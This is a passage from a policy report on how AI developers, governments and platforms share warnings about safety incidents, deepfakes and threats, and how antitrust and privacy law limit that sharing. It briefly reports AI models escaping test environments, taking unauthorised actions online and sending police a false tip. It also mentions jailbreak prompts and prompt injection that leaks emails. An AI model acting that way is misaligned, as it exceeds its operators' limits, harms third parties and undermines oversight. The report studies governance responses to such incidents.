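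Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from sharing such details. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. A candid account of who knew what, and when, would help other developers but could also help the plaintiffs. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged a related worry, that critical findings might deter developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They said this affected some drafting decisions but that they stood by their conclusions.

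Government evaluators were another source of safety information. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. An evaluator that tests several companies' models can notice a shared problem before any of the companies discloses it.

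### What companies and governments did next

In the months after the break-ins, companies and the US government announced several new arrangements. As published accounts describe them, none requires developers to tell one another about incidents.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who argued that the companies did not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate. Lehane announced no commitment to exchange particular information. A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give developers a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and model copying. The bill would not require them to share it.

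The same three companies plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the Trump administration.

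The planned authority comes closest to requiring developers to share information that would help rivals, because members might have to report incidents to it and it could pass the lessons on. However, the companies have not settled what powers it will have to enforce its standards, and it would not help other developers if it only collected reports.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, prevent them from hacking other systems, and accept independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. These controls might prevent incidents, but Duball mentions no requirement for signatories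 to warn each other when one occurs. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

The government made firmer demands in October, after Anthropic disclosed more cases of models doing things nobody had asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the president's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The information would go to the government, and Hoefer describes no rule about passing it to other developers.

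Soon afterwards, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The escapes at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack would probably have met this definition.

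The guidance also covers near-misses and sets up ways to report them to the three agencies. If the agencies removed identifying details and circulated the reports, every developer could learn from one company's near-miss. The common definitions would also help developers record incidents in the same way, making them easier to compare.

Fast reporting still depends on fast detection. Hoefer describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A rule requiring disclosure within an hour of discovery would have shortened the delay by only a week or two.

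Existing reporting laws have similar gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, explains that California officials did not consider the Hugging Face incident serious enough to trigger the state's mandatory reporting rule. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and ensuring that other developers receive the lessons. It also recommends that governments try out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

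### The case for a threat centre

Hersman's proposed AI threat fusion centre would go further than any of these arrangements. Developers can see what users ask a chatbot but may not know who is asking or why a particular request matters. Intelligence agencies cannot see those requests, though they may know which hostile groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon. Hersman argues that companies need real intelligence to design good safeguards and that the government needs prompt reports of suspicious behaviour.

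The centre would have its own secure offices and computers and a core staff with security clearances. Companies would send it suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user records. Staff would prepare versions of secret reports without the most sensitive parts, so that more people at the companies could read them. Hersman would start with biological threats, where existing channels are weakest.

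A centre could also combine evidence from rivals that might hesitate to exchange it directly. One developer might see a group ask about obtaining a pathogen, while another sees the same group ask about laboratory equipment. Neither request may be alarming by itself, but the centre's analysts could connect them and warn both companies without giving either company's data to the other.

Companies may also need encouragement to report. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an AI company might not alert the authorities for fear of leaking trade secrets or facing regulatory liability. Hersman proposes barring the government from using the centre's information to punish companies and giving legal protection to those that report in good faith. Companies and the government would jointly govern the centre, so that companies would also receive information.

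Developers have a recent reason to doubt such promises. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak and disputed the decision. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. After this, a developer might hesitate to report the next jailbreak to a government-linked centre. Hersman cites the episode as evidence that both sides need a regular process, but it also shows how much pressure the proposed firewall would have to withstand.

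Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's agreement and developers' direct contacts with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argues that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He runs one of the channels that a new centre might overshadow, but his point about speed is fair. Hersman herself expects few people at the companies to get clearances, which would exclude many of the engineers who build safeguards.

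Export controls would be harder to work around than clearances. A finding that a model can help with a weapon may be controlled information, and a developer that sends it to the wrong person can face civil or criminal penalties. Hersman thinks a formal centre could make clear who may receive such findings, but she concedes that changing some of the restrictions may require new legislation. Until then, a company's lawyers could still advise it not to share its findings.

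The argument for a centre is strongest where the information developers lack is secret. It does not apply to the summer's break-ins, which developers could have discussed without any intelligence about hostile groups. Developers needed to notice what their own models were doing and tell the other companies promptly. The Forum's members could agree to do that now, for example by warning one another within a day or two whenever a model escapes a test environment, even if they do not yet know why.

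## What election accords made companies exchange

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among them. The total later reached 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*. The companies promised much about their own products but very little about warning one another.

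### The eight commitments

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate or election official, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover models intended mainly for business customers or fake news articles written by a chatbot.

| What signatories promised | Does it require an exchange with another company? |
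|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology to identify AI-generated content or certify its origin | No, though a label helps more if other companies can read it |
| 2. Assess their models for election risks | No |
| 3. Try to detect deceptive content on their own platforms | No, though they may read identifiers that AI companies attach |
| 4. Deal appropriately with the content they detect | No |
| 5. Share best practices and explore ways to share tools or technical signals | Yes |
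| 6. Tell the public how they address such content | No |
| 7. Engage with civil society groups and academics | No |
| 8. Support public education | No |

Even the fifth commitment is weak. Signatories promised to share best practices, but they promised only "exploring pathways" to share tools and technical signals, which a company could arguably do by attending a few meetings.

The accord created no shared database or contact list. It did not require a company that found a fake to tell anyone. One of its goals was a "swift" response to incidents, but it set no deadline. The commitments ran only through 2024. The signatories described the accord as a voluntary framework and never presented it as a warning system.

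### What the signatories said they did

In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories. He asked those with content platforms how they were sharing information about manipulated media, and whether they would commit to a common database of content that broke their rules.

Microsoft replied by describing hash sharing for child abuse material, terrorism and intimate images. It named no equivalent for elections and did not give a yes or no answer about the database. It said the existing exchanges work because they rely on "robust and clear shared taxonomies" of content that is likely to break every member's rules.

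Election fakes are harder to classify because the same altered video may be deceptive on one account and satirical on another. Under the accord, platforms were also meant to take care to protect satire and political expression. But companies can share a video's hash without agreeing on what to do about the video, as GIFCT's members do. A database limited to fakes about voting dates and polling places would also avoid many of the hardest judgements.

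In August, Senator Mark Warner's office published the AI companies' replies in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). Warner was "deeply concerned" by the lack of robust, standardised ways to share information, with less than 100 days before the presidential election.

The signatories' progress reports on the accord's website, which cover the period to September 2024, mostly describe labels, usage policies and public education. Some also describe useful technical help. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, let the security company Reality Defender use its models and methods to improve deepfake detection. Microsoft gave TrueMedia, a non-profit that also signed the accord, access to detection software, staff and data. TrueMedia then offered free detection tools to journalists and governments but closed in January 2025.

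OpenAI came closest to reporting specific warnings. It said it had disrupted several covert influence operations and shared threat intelligence with governments, civil society and industry. It did not name the companies that received this intelligence or say what they did with it.

### What the Brennan Center could and could not check

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed all 27 signatories a year after the launch. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used the replies to Warner, the progress reports and its own request for information. For each company, it rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, and kept the best rating from the three sources.

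About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, and 12 responded to the Brennan Center. The center said that less than half submitted a progress report, although the accord's website has reports from 14 of the 27. Across these three opportunities to share information, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments.

These ratings measure what companies reported, which the reviewers accepted without checking because the accord provided no audit and no common measures. A bad rating is also weak evidence of inaction. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) attributes 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings to companies' failure to submit a report.

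The Brennan Center (2025) rated nine companies as having met the fifth commitment, nine as having partly met it, and nine as not having met it or not having reported. The nine "met" ratings were based largely on memberships, grants, technical standards and open-source tools. IBM, for example, earned "met" by releasing software toolkits and belonging to industry alliances. Snap told Warner it had information-sharing agreements with other companies, which sounds much closer to an exchange of warnings. It was rated only "partly met" because it gave no details. Microsoft and TikTok cited hash sharing, but for other kinds of abuse.

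Google's reply to the Brennan Center (2025) shows how broadly companies interpret "information sharing". In 2023, Google had separately promised the White House that it would work toward sharing information about safety risks with companies and governments. Its examples of such sharing included a contribution to a government research programme, a safety benchmark and a public contest to find prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. Other developers could test their models on the contest's prompts, so the contest may have been directly useful, but none of the examples was a warning about a particular fake or the people behind it.

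### Why a provenance label is not a warning

Signatories mainly exchanged provenance data, which records where a file came from. Several companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. An image generator attaches a signed record to each picture, and a social network that receives the picture can read the record and add a label.

This works across companies. TikTok began reading the records in May 2024, and LinkedIn labels images that carry them. Meta started labelling images from other companies' generators that month, using shared industry signals. Labelling is a protective step that a platform might not have taken without the record, so the record can count as usable information.

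However, the record shows only how someone made the file, not whether the picture is deceptive. A campaign's harmless AI illustration may carry the same record as a fake photograph of a ballot being destroyed. Someone who wants to deceive voters can also remove the record, often just by taking a screenshot, or use a generator that never attaches one.

If a platform found a recording that used a candidate's cloned voice to tell supporters to vote on the wrong day, it could warn other platforms by sending them a fingerprint of the recording and the names of the accounts that posted it. It could also send the recording to ElevenLabs, which says it can trace audio made with its tools to the account that produced it. ElevenLabs could then close that account and look for other recordings the same customer had made. The accord allowed companies to take these steps but did not require them to.

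### The defence of the accord

Supporters can argue that the accord's main benefits were shared expectations and personal contacts. Before the accord, an investigator at TikTok might not have known whom to call at a small voice-cloning company. A phone call between two people who met through the accord would leave no public record, and companies may have good reasons not to publicise an investigation. The lack of published warnings therefore doesn't prove that companies sent none.

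In a report on its work in the European Union, Microsoft said it believed the accord and the companies' joint work had helped limit the impact of deceptive AI content in the EU's 2024 elections. They may have helped, but a lack of serious attempts, voters' scepticism or safeguards that companies would have built anyway could also explain the limited impact. As a signatory, Microsoft also has an interest in the accord's reputation.

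The Brennan Center accepted that the accord was a positive step and that substantive progress reports gave the public some accountability. The argument that signatories were in contact privately would be easier to accept if they had published even a yearly count of the incidents they had warned one another about.

### Tips from US agencies in 2018 and 2020

US agencies gave platforms much more specific information before the accord existed. The FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and officials met with technology companies before the next two national elections. By August 2020, the companies at these meetings included Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Reddit and Twitter.

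Two days before the 2018 midterms, US law enforcement told Facebook about accounts that might have foreign links. Facebook announced the next day that it had blocked about 30 Facebook accounts and 85 Instagram accounts. In 2020, an FBI tip helped Facebook find 13 accounts and two pages connected to Peace Data, a fake news outlet run by people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Twitter suspended five accounts. These tips were specific, and the 2018 tip gave Facebook time to act before election day.

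CISA ran a second channel, known as switchboarding. State and local election officials sent the agency posts they believed were false, such as claims about voting procedures, and it forwarded them to the platforms, which decided what to do under their own rules. Switchboarding was much more contentious than the FBI's tips about foreign accounts, because the posts could come from Americans expressing their opinions. CISA stopped the practice after the 2020 election.

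Vague warnings also caused problems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later recalled that the FBI had told Facebook to be alert for Russian propaganda before the 2020 vote. Facebook then temporarily limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which was not Russian disinformation. The warning gave Facebook a reason to be suspicious but no way to check whether this particular story was Russian propaganda.

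Missouri and Louisiana sued over the federal government's contacts with platforms, and in July 2023 a federal judge restricted those contacts. The order still allowed contact about crime and foreign election interference, but in November Meta said the government's tips about foreign interference had stopped in July. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had unlawfully pressured the companies.

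Contacts had resumed by then, but they did not last. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election security on leave.

### The EU's rapid response system

Private organisations provide most of the warnings in the European Union's rapid response system, which operates for a limited time around an election. The system is based on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary code. According to the code's official website, signatories that are not platforms, such as fact-checkers and civil society groups, report urgent content, accounts or trends to the relevant platforms and discuss them. The platforms review each report under their own policies and do not commit to any particular action.

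A fact-checker can send TikTok the address of a specific video, so TikTok does not have to search for a match. The fact-checker may also get a reply through the discussion. But the system is not designed mainly for rival companies to warn one another, so if a fact-checker reports a video only to TikTok, Meta may not learn about a copy on Instagram.

Membership in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation affects who can receive a warning. Its 42 listed signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft's advertising and search services, LinkedIn and TikTok. X left in 2023. A European Commission spokesman said 44 signatories were in the rapid response system for Hungary's 2026 election, the Irish news site Gript reported. They activated the system before the vote and planned to keep it running until a week afterwards.

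Neither number shows how many reports the platforms received, how quickly they reviewed them or how often they acted. The code became part of the EU's Digital Services Act framework on 1 July 2025, and platforms published their first reports under the new arrangement in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that when EU authorities approved the change, they called on signatories to develop the rapid response system further.

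| Arrangement | Who sends | Who receives | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich accord | Any signatory that chooses to | Whichever companies it chooses | Best practices, and possibly tools or signals |
| US agency contacts | The FBI, or election officials through CISA | Platforms | Accounts, posts and general warnings |
| EU rapid response system | Fact-checkers, civil society and other non-platform signatories | The relevant platforms | Content, accounts and trends |

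### The 2026 US midterms

The accord's commitments had expired by the November 2026 midterms. In March, Warner (2026) still called the 2024 accord and C2PA "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media ahead of the vote. He mentioned no successor to the accord and warned of an "abrupt pullback in federal resources".

Warner sent the letters to 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google, TikTok's US business and Reddit (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He urged AI companies to share their detection methods with platforms through trusted channels. He also urged platforms to "initiate" ways of sharing information about detecting manipulated content, which suggests he thought existing arrangements were inadequate two years after the Munich accord.

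The letters predate the election by almost eight months, so they cannot show whether companies renewed the accord, replaced it or exchanged warnings during the campaign. Six AI companies signed a joint commitment at the White House in September, but its reported promises concerned hacking, monitoring and audits, so it was not an obvious replacement. The number of AI-made campaign ads would not answer these questions either, because many such ads deceive nobody, and a platform may have removed a dangerous fake after a private warning while thousands of permitted ads kept running.

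## Checking what competition and privacy law allow

A company that wants to warn its rivals usually has to ask its lawyers first. Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, and privacy law limits what they may pass on about their users. Either law can stop the sender from sharing a warning or the recipient from acting on it.

### How US law weighs an exchange between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It can apply to exchanges of information because rivals who know one another's plans can stop competing without explicitly agreeing to. If every petrol station in a town tells the others what it will charge tomorrow, none of them has much reason to cut its price.

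*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that US courts mostly judge agreements between rivals in one of two ways. They usually condemn price fixing, market division and limits on output "per se", that is, without considering the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange of information usually falls under the rule of reason unless it is part of something worse, such as a price-fixing deal.

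Exchanges of information about prices, costs, output and future plans are the most sensitive. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court explained that current, detailed data raise more concern than old or averaged data. Exchanges among fewer companies also raise more concern, because a small group can coordinate more easily. Courts then consider the exchange's benefits and whether the companies could have achieved them by sharing less.

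Safety warnings are usable only if they are specific and recent. Until 2023, the federal agencies offered safe harbours for some exchanges of price and cost data if the data was at least three months old and met other conditions. Many companies relied on these safe harbours before the agencies withdrew them, according to ArentFox Schiff, a law firm. But a three-month-old list of attackers' servers would be nearly worthless. Since a safety body can't make its warnings old or vague, it has to protect itself by leaving out anything that would help members set prices or plan products.

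### The protection for cyber-threat sharing

Some companies hesitated to share information on cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* summarises their reasoning that threat data is highly technical and very different from current or future prices and output. The agencies still expected companies to have safeguards against sharing competitively sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014).

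The antitrust policy statement only described how the FTC and DOJ would enforce the law. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement gave companies no safe harbour or protection from liability. Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement also did not change privacy law. The Stored Communications Act, for example, bars online services from disclosing the contents of users' messages, with some exceptions, but lets them give other account records to private companies.

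Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another deal with a threat. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

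The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until the 11th. It first lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That renewal ran until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act again, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

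Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, DiMolfetta reported in November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

A lapse does not make sharing illegal, but companies that share during one lack the Act's protections, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains. The February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they could not have counted on it at the time, and a cautious lawyer might have told them to stop.

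### The missing guidelines

For exchanges that the 2015 Act does not cover, companies used to consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the FTC and DOJ issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The agencies said the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The withdrawal did not change the law, and Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies cautioned it did not change how they would examine collaborations either.

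The DOJ and FTC do not appear to have issued a replacement. In February 2026, they asked the public what new guidance should contain (DOJ and FTC, 2026), and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several research groups asked them to address AI security. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

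A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a specific plan. Either can take months, which may be acceptable for setting up a new sharing body but is far too slow for a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and wants to call a rival company the same day.

### Five exchanges between two AI developers

Suppose two rival developers, A and B, both sell access to advanced models. The risk ratings below are rough judgements because US courts have had little chance to rule on AI safety exchanges.

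| What A does | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends B the address of a server that attacked A | Very low | The 2015 Act covers it while in force |
| Sends B a prompt that defeats A's safeguards | Low | B can use it to fix a flaw but not to set prices |
| Tells B that A's unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen | Moderate | The warning also reveals A's progress on a future product |
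| Tells B when A will release its next model | High | B can plan its own launch around the date |
| Agrees with B to refuse a customer or delay a model | Very high | The companies stop deciding independently |

The 2015 Act may not cover the prompt. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which could describe a jailbreak, but the Act deals with threats to computer systems and the information on them. A prompt that tricks an AI agent into leaking someone's emails fits well. One that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may not, because nobody has broken into a computer system. Just Security argues that the Act does not cover current AI risks. Even so, sending the prompt should be fairly safe under the rule of reason, for the same reasons the agencies gave in 2014.

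A can make the pathogen warning legally safer by leaving out commercial details. B needs to know which test revealed the danger and which safeguards failed, but not the model's scores in other subjects, its price or its launch date. A can also send the warning only to B's safety staff and limit what they may do with it, as the Frontier Model Forum does with its list of permitted uses.

Knowing A's release date does little to help B protect against harm. If A's new model might help attackers break into power networks, the networks' operators may need advance notice, which A can give them without telling B.

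### From passing on facts to agreeing on conduct

Two Supreme Court cases help explain why the last row is much riskier than the first. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed cement makers to pool information about builders' contracts, which they did partly because some builders were using the contracts to obtain cement they were not entitled to. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and it rejected their argument that they needed the boycott to protect themselves from copying.

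Similarly, an AI developer that suspects a customer of copying its model can probably tell a rival what it saw, and the rival can investigate and close the account under its own rules. If the two agree in advance that neither will serve anyone on a shared list, they look more like the dress designers. This difference gives companies a legal reason to prefer the approach of Lantern and GIFCT, where each recipient decides for itself what to do about a match.

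Jointly delaying a model is riskier still, because a court could treat the delay as a limit on output and condemn it per se. A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial.

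The antitrust risk of a pause depends heavily on its form. A developer that stops work on its own raises little concern because it has made no agreement with its rivals. A contract requiring several developers to stop whenever one model fails a safety test carries considerable risk. Felstead thinks a scheme in which each company deals separately with the same independent auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. If a law required the pause, companies that obeyed it would not be breaking antitrust law. In voluntary schemes, commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they are also good evidence of an agreement between rivals.

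Work on common standards can lead to an antitrust claim, as X's lawsuit over the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) shows. The World Federation of Advertisers set up GARM in 2019 to help brands keep their advertisements away from harmful content. In August 2024, X sued the federation and several large advertisers, alleging that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising after Elon Musk bought the company. An advertiser may decide on its own to stop buying from X, so the case depended on the claim that they had acted together.

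The federation closed GARM within days, citing limited resources. More than a year and a half later, in March 2026, a federal trial judge in Texas dismissed the suit because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law is meant to prevent. The ruling offers AI developers limited reassurance because GARM's members were customers of X, whereas developers that delayed their models together would be direct rivals holding back their own products.

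### Requests for an AI exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would protect information sharing and also let developers agree to delay or limit a model to reduce a listed security risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. Recipients of shared information would need internal controls to limit its use for purposes other than security.

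An earlier proposal, which Representative Bob Latta filed with the House Rules Committee in June, relied more on officials' judgment. It gave no protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were not acting in good faith.

The Senate bill has two gaps. Its information-sharing exemption does not cover price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but this list of exclusions omits future competitive plans, which the 2015 Act mentions. A developer might therefore argue that it could tell a rival when it planned to release a dangerous model. The second gap is that the exclusions do not apply to agreed delays. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall, but the notices would be secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit.

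AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill had not advanced beyond its introduction on 23 July. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration suspected them of trying to protect their lead. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

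Even discussing a slowdown in public has had legal consequences. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver. The statements show that the companies were interested in slowing down, but do not by themselves prove an agreement.

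### A real barrier or a convenient excuse

Supporters of an exemption point to the caution of company lawyers. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often privately cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. A lawyer who approves a call to a rival risks years in court and triple damages for the company. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify model copying and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The Just Security article was written by advocates who helped develop the idea behind the Senate bill, but Meserole's account is specific. It also fits the case law, because detecting copying mostly requires facts, while countering it may require a joint refusal to serve someone.

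Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, take the opposite view and call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests. In November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

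The companies' conduct supports the sceptics on simple exchanges of facts. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement without an antitrust exemption for AI, three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and OpenAI's policy chief later said they did not need an exemption to cooperate. Antitrust law would therefore be a weak excuse for a developer that did not tell its rivals an agent had escaped from a test. Embarrassment or fear of lawsuits from the victims would be a more plausible explanation.

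Antitrust law is a much more serious obstacle to agreements about which customers to serve or when to release a model. New guidance would still help with simple exchanges, especially at small companies that cannot afford long legal reviews, though it would not stop private lawsuits. It would also make it harder for companies to defend their silence. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made this point about the Senate bill, saying that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

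### European competition rules

EU law can be stricter than US law about information exchanges. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat some exchanges, such as those about future prices, as illegal by their nature, so the Commission does not have to prove they had any effect. A single meeting can be enough to break the law. A company that only listens to a rival's plans can be liable, because EU courts presume that it will take them into account unless it clearly objects.

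Companies can defend an information exchange that restricts competition if it brings real benefits, consumers get a fair share of them, the exchange goes no further than necessary, and enough competition remains. They should rarely need that defence to share a malicious server's address.

Technical cooperation between competitors can break competition law. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other joint work, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same logic, AI developers could probably agree to use a common format for reporting jailbreaks, but not to avoid competing on the strength of their safeguards.

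### Personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to usernames, email addresses and often internet addresses. A company needs a legal basis to share them, usually its "legitimate interests". The company must then show that the sharing is necessary and that the affected person's rights do not outweigh those interests. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, which helps banks and cyber-threat centres. EU cybersecurity law also requires member states to let organisations exchange threat information voluntarily.

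Leads about child abuse are harder to share. The GDPR restricts private companies' use of data about criminal offences, and a signal that labels someone a suspected groomer may come close to being such data. Companies also have to tell users how they share data, and they need a lawful way to send data to the United States. These rules favour sharing a few well-documented signals with the companies concerned over sending long lists to everyone.

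A separate EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages. Since December 2020 it has applied to online messaging and email services, so scanning messages for abuse images would normally be unlawful. The EU adopted a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning in 2021 and later extended it, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament and national governments failed to agree on another extension. A company that wants to scan private messages in the EU has to confirm that lawmakers have restored the exemption or find another legal basis.

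Without the exemption, a company can still receive hashes from NCMEC or the IWF and check public posts, which the exemption never covered. It may not be able to check private messages, where offenders often exchange material. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU during a similar gap before the temporary exemption took effect in 2021. NCMEC recorded a 58 percent fall in reports linked to the EU over the first 18 weeks of that gap.

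### When a company searches for the government

The US Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies, so Google can scan its users' files for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without a warrant. If the government required or directed the scanning, a court might treat Google as its agent. The search would then generally need a warrant, and without one a judge could exclude the images from a trial. For this reason, US law does not require companies to look for CSAM, although it does require them to report any they find.

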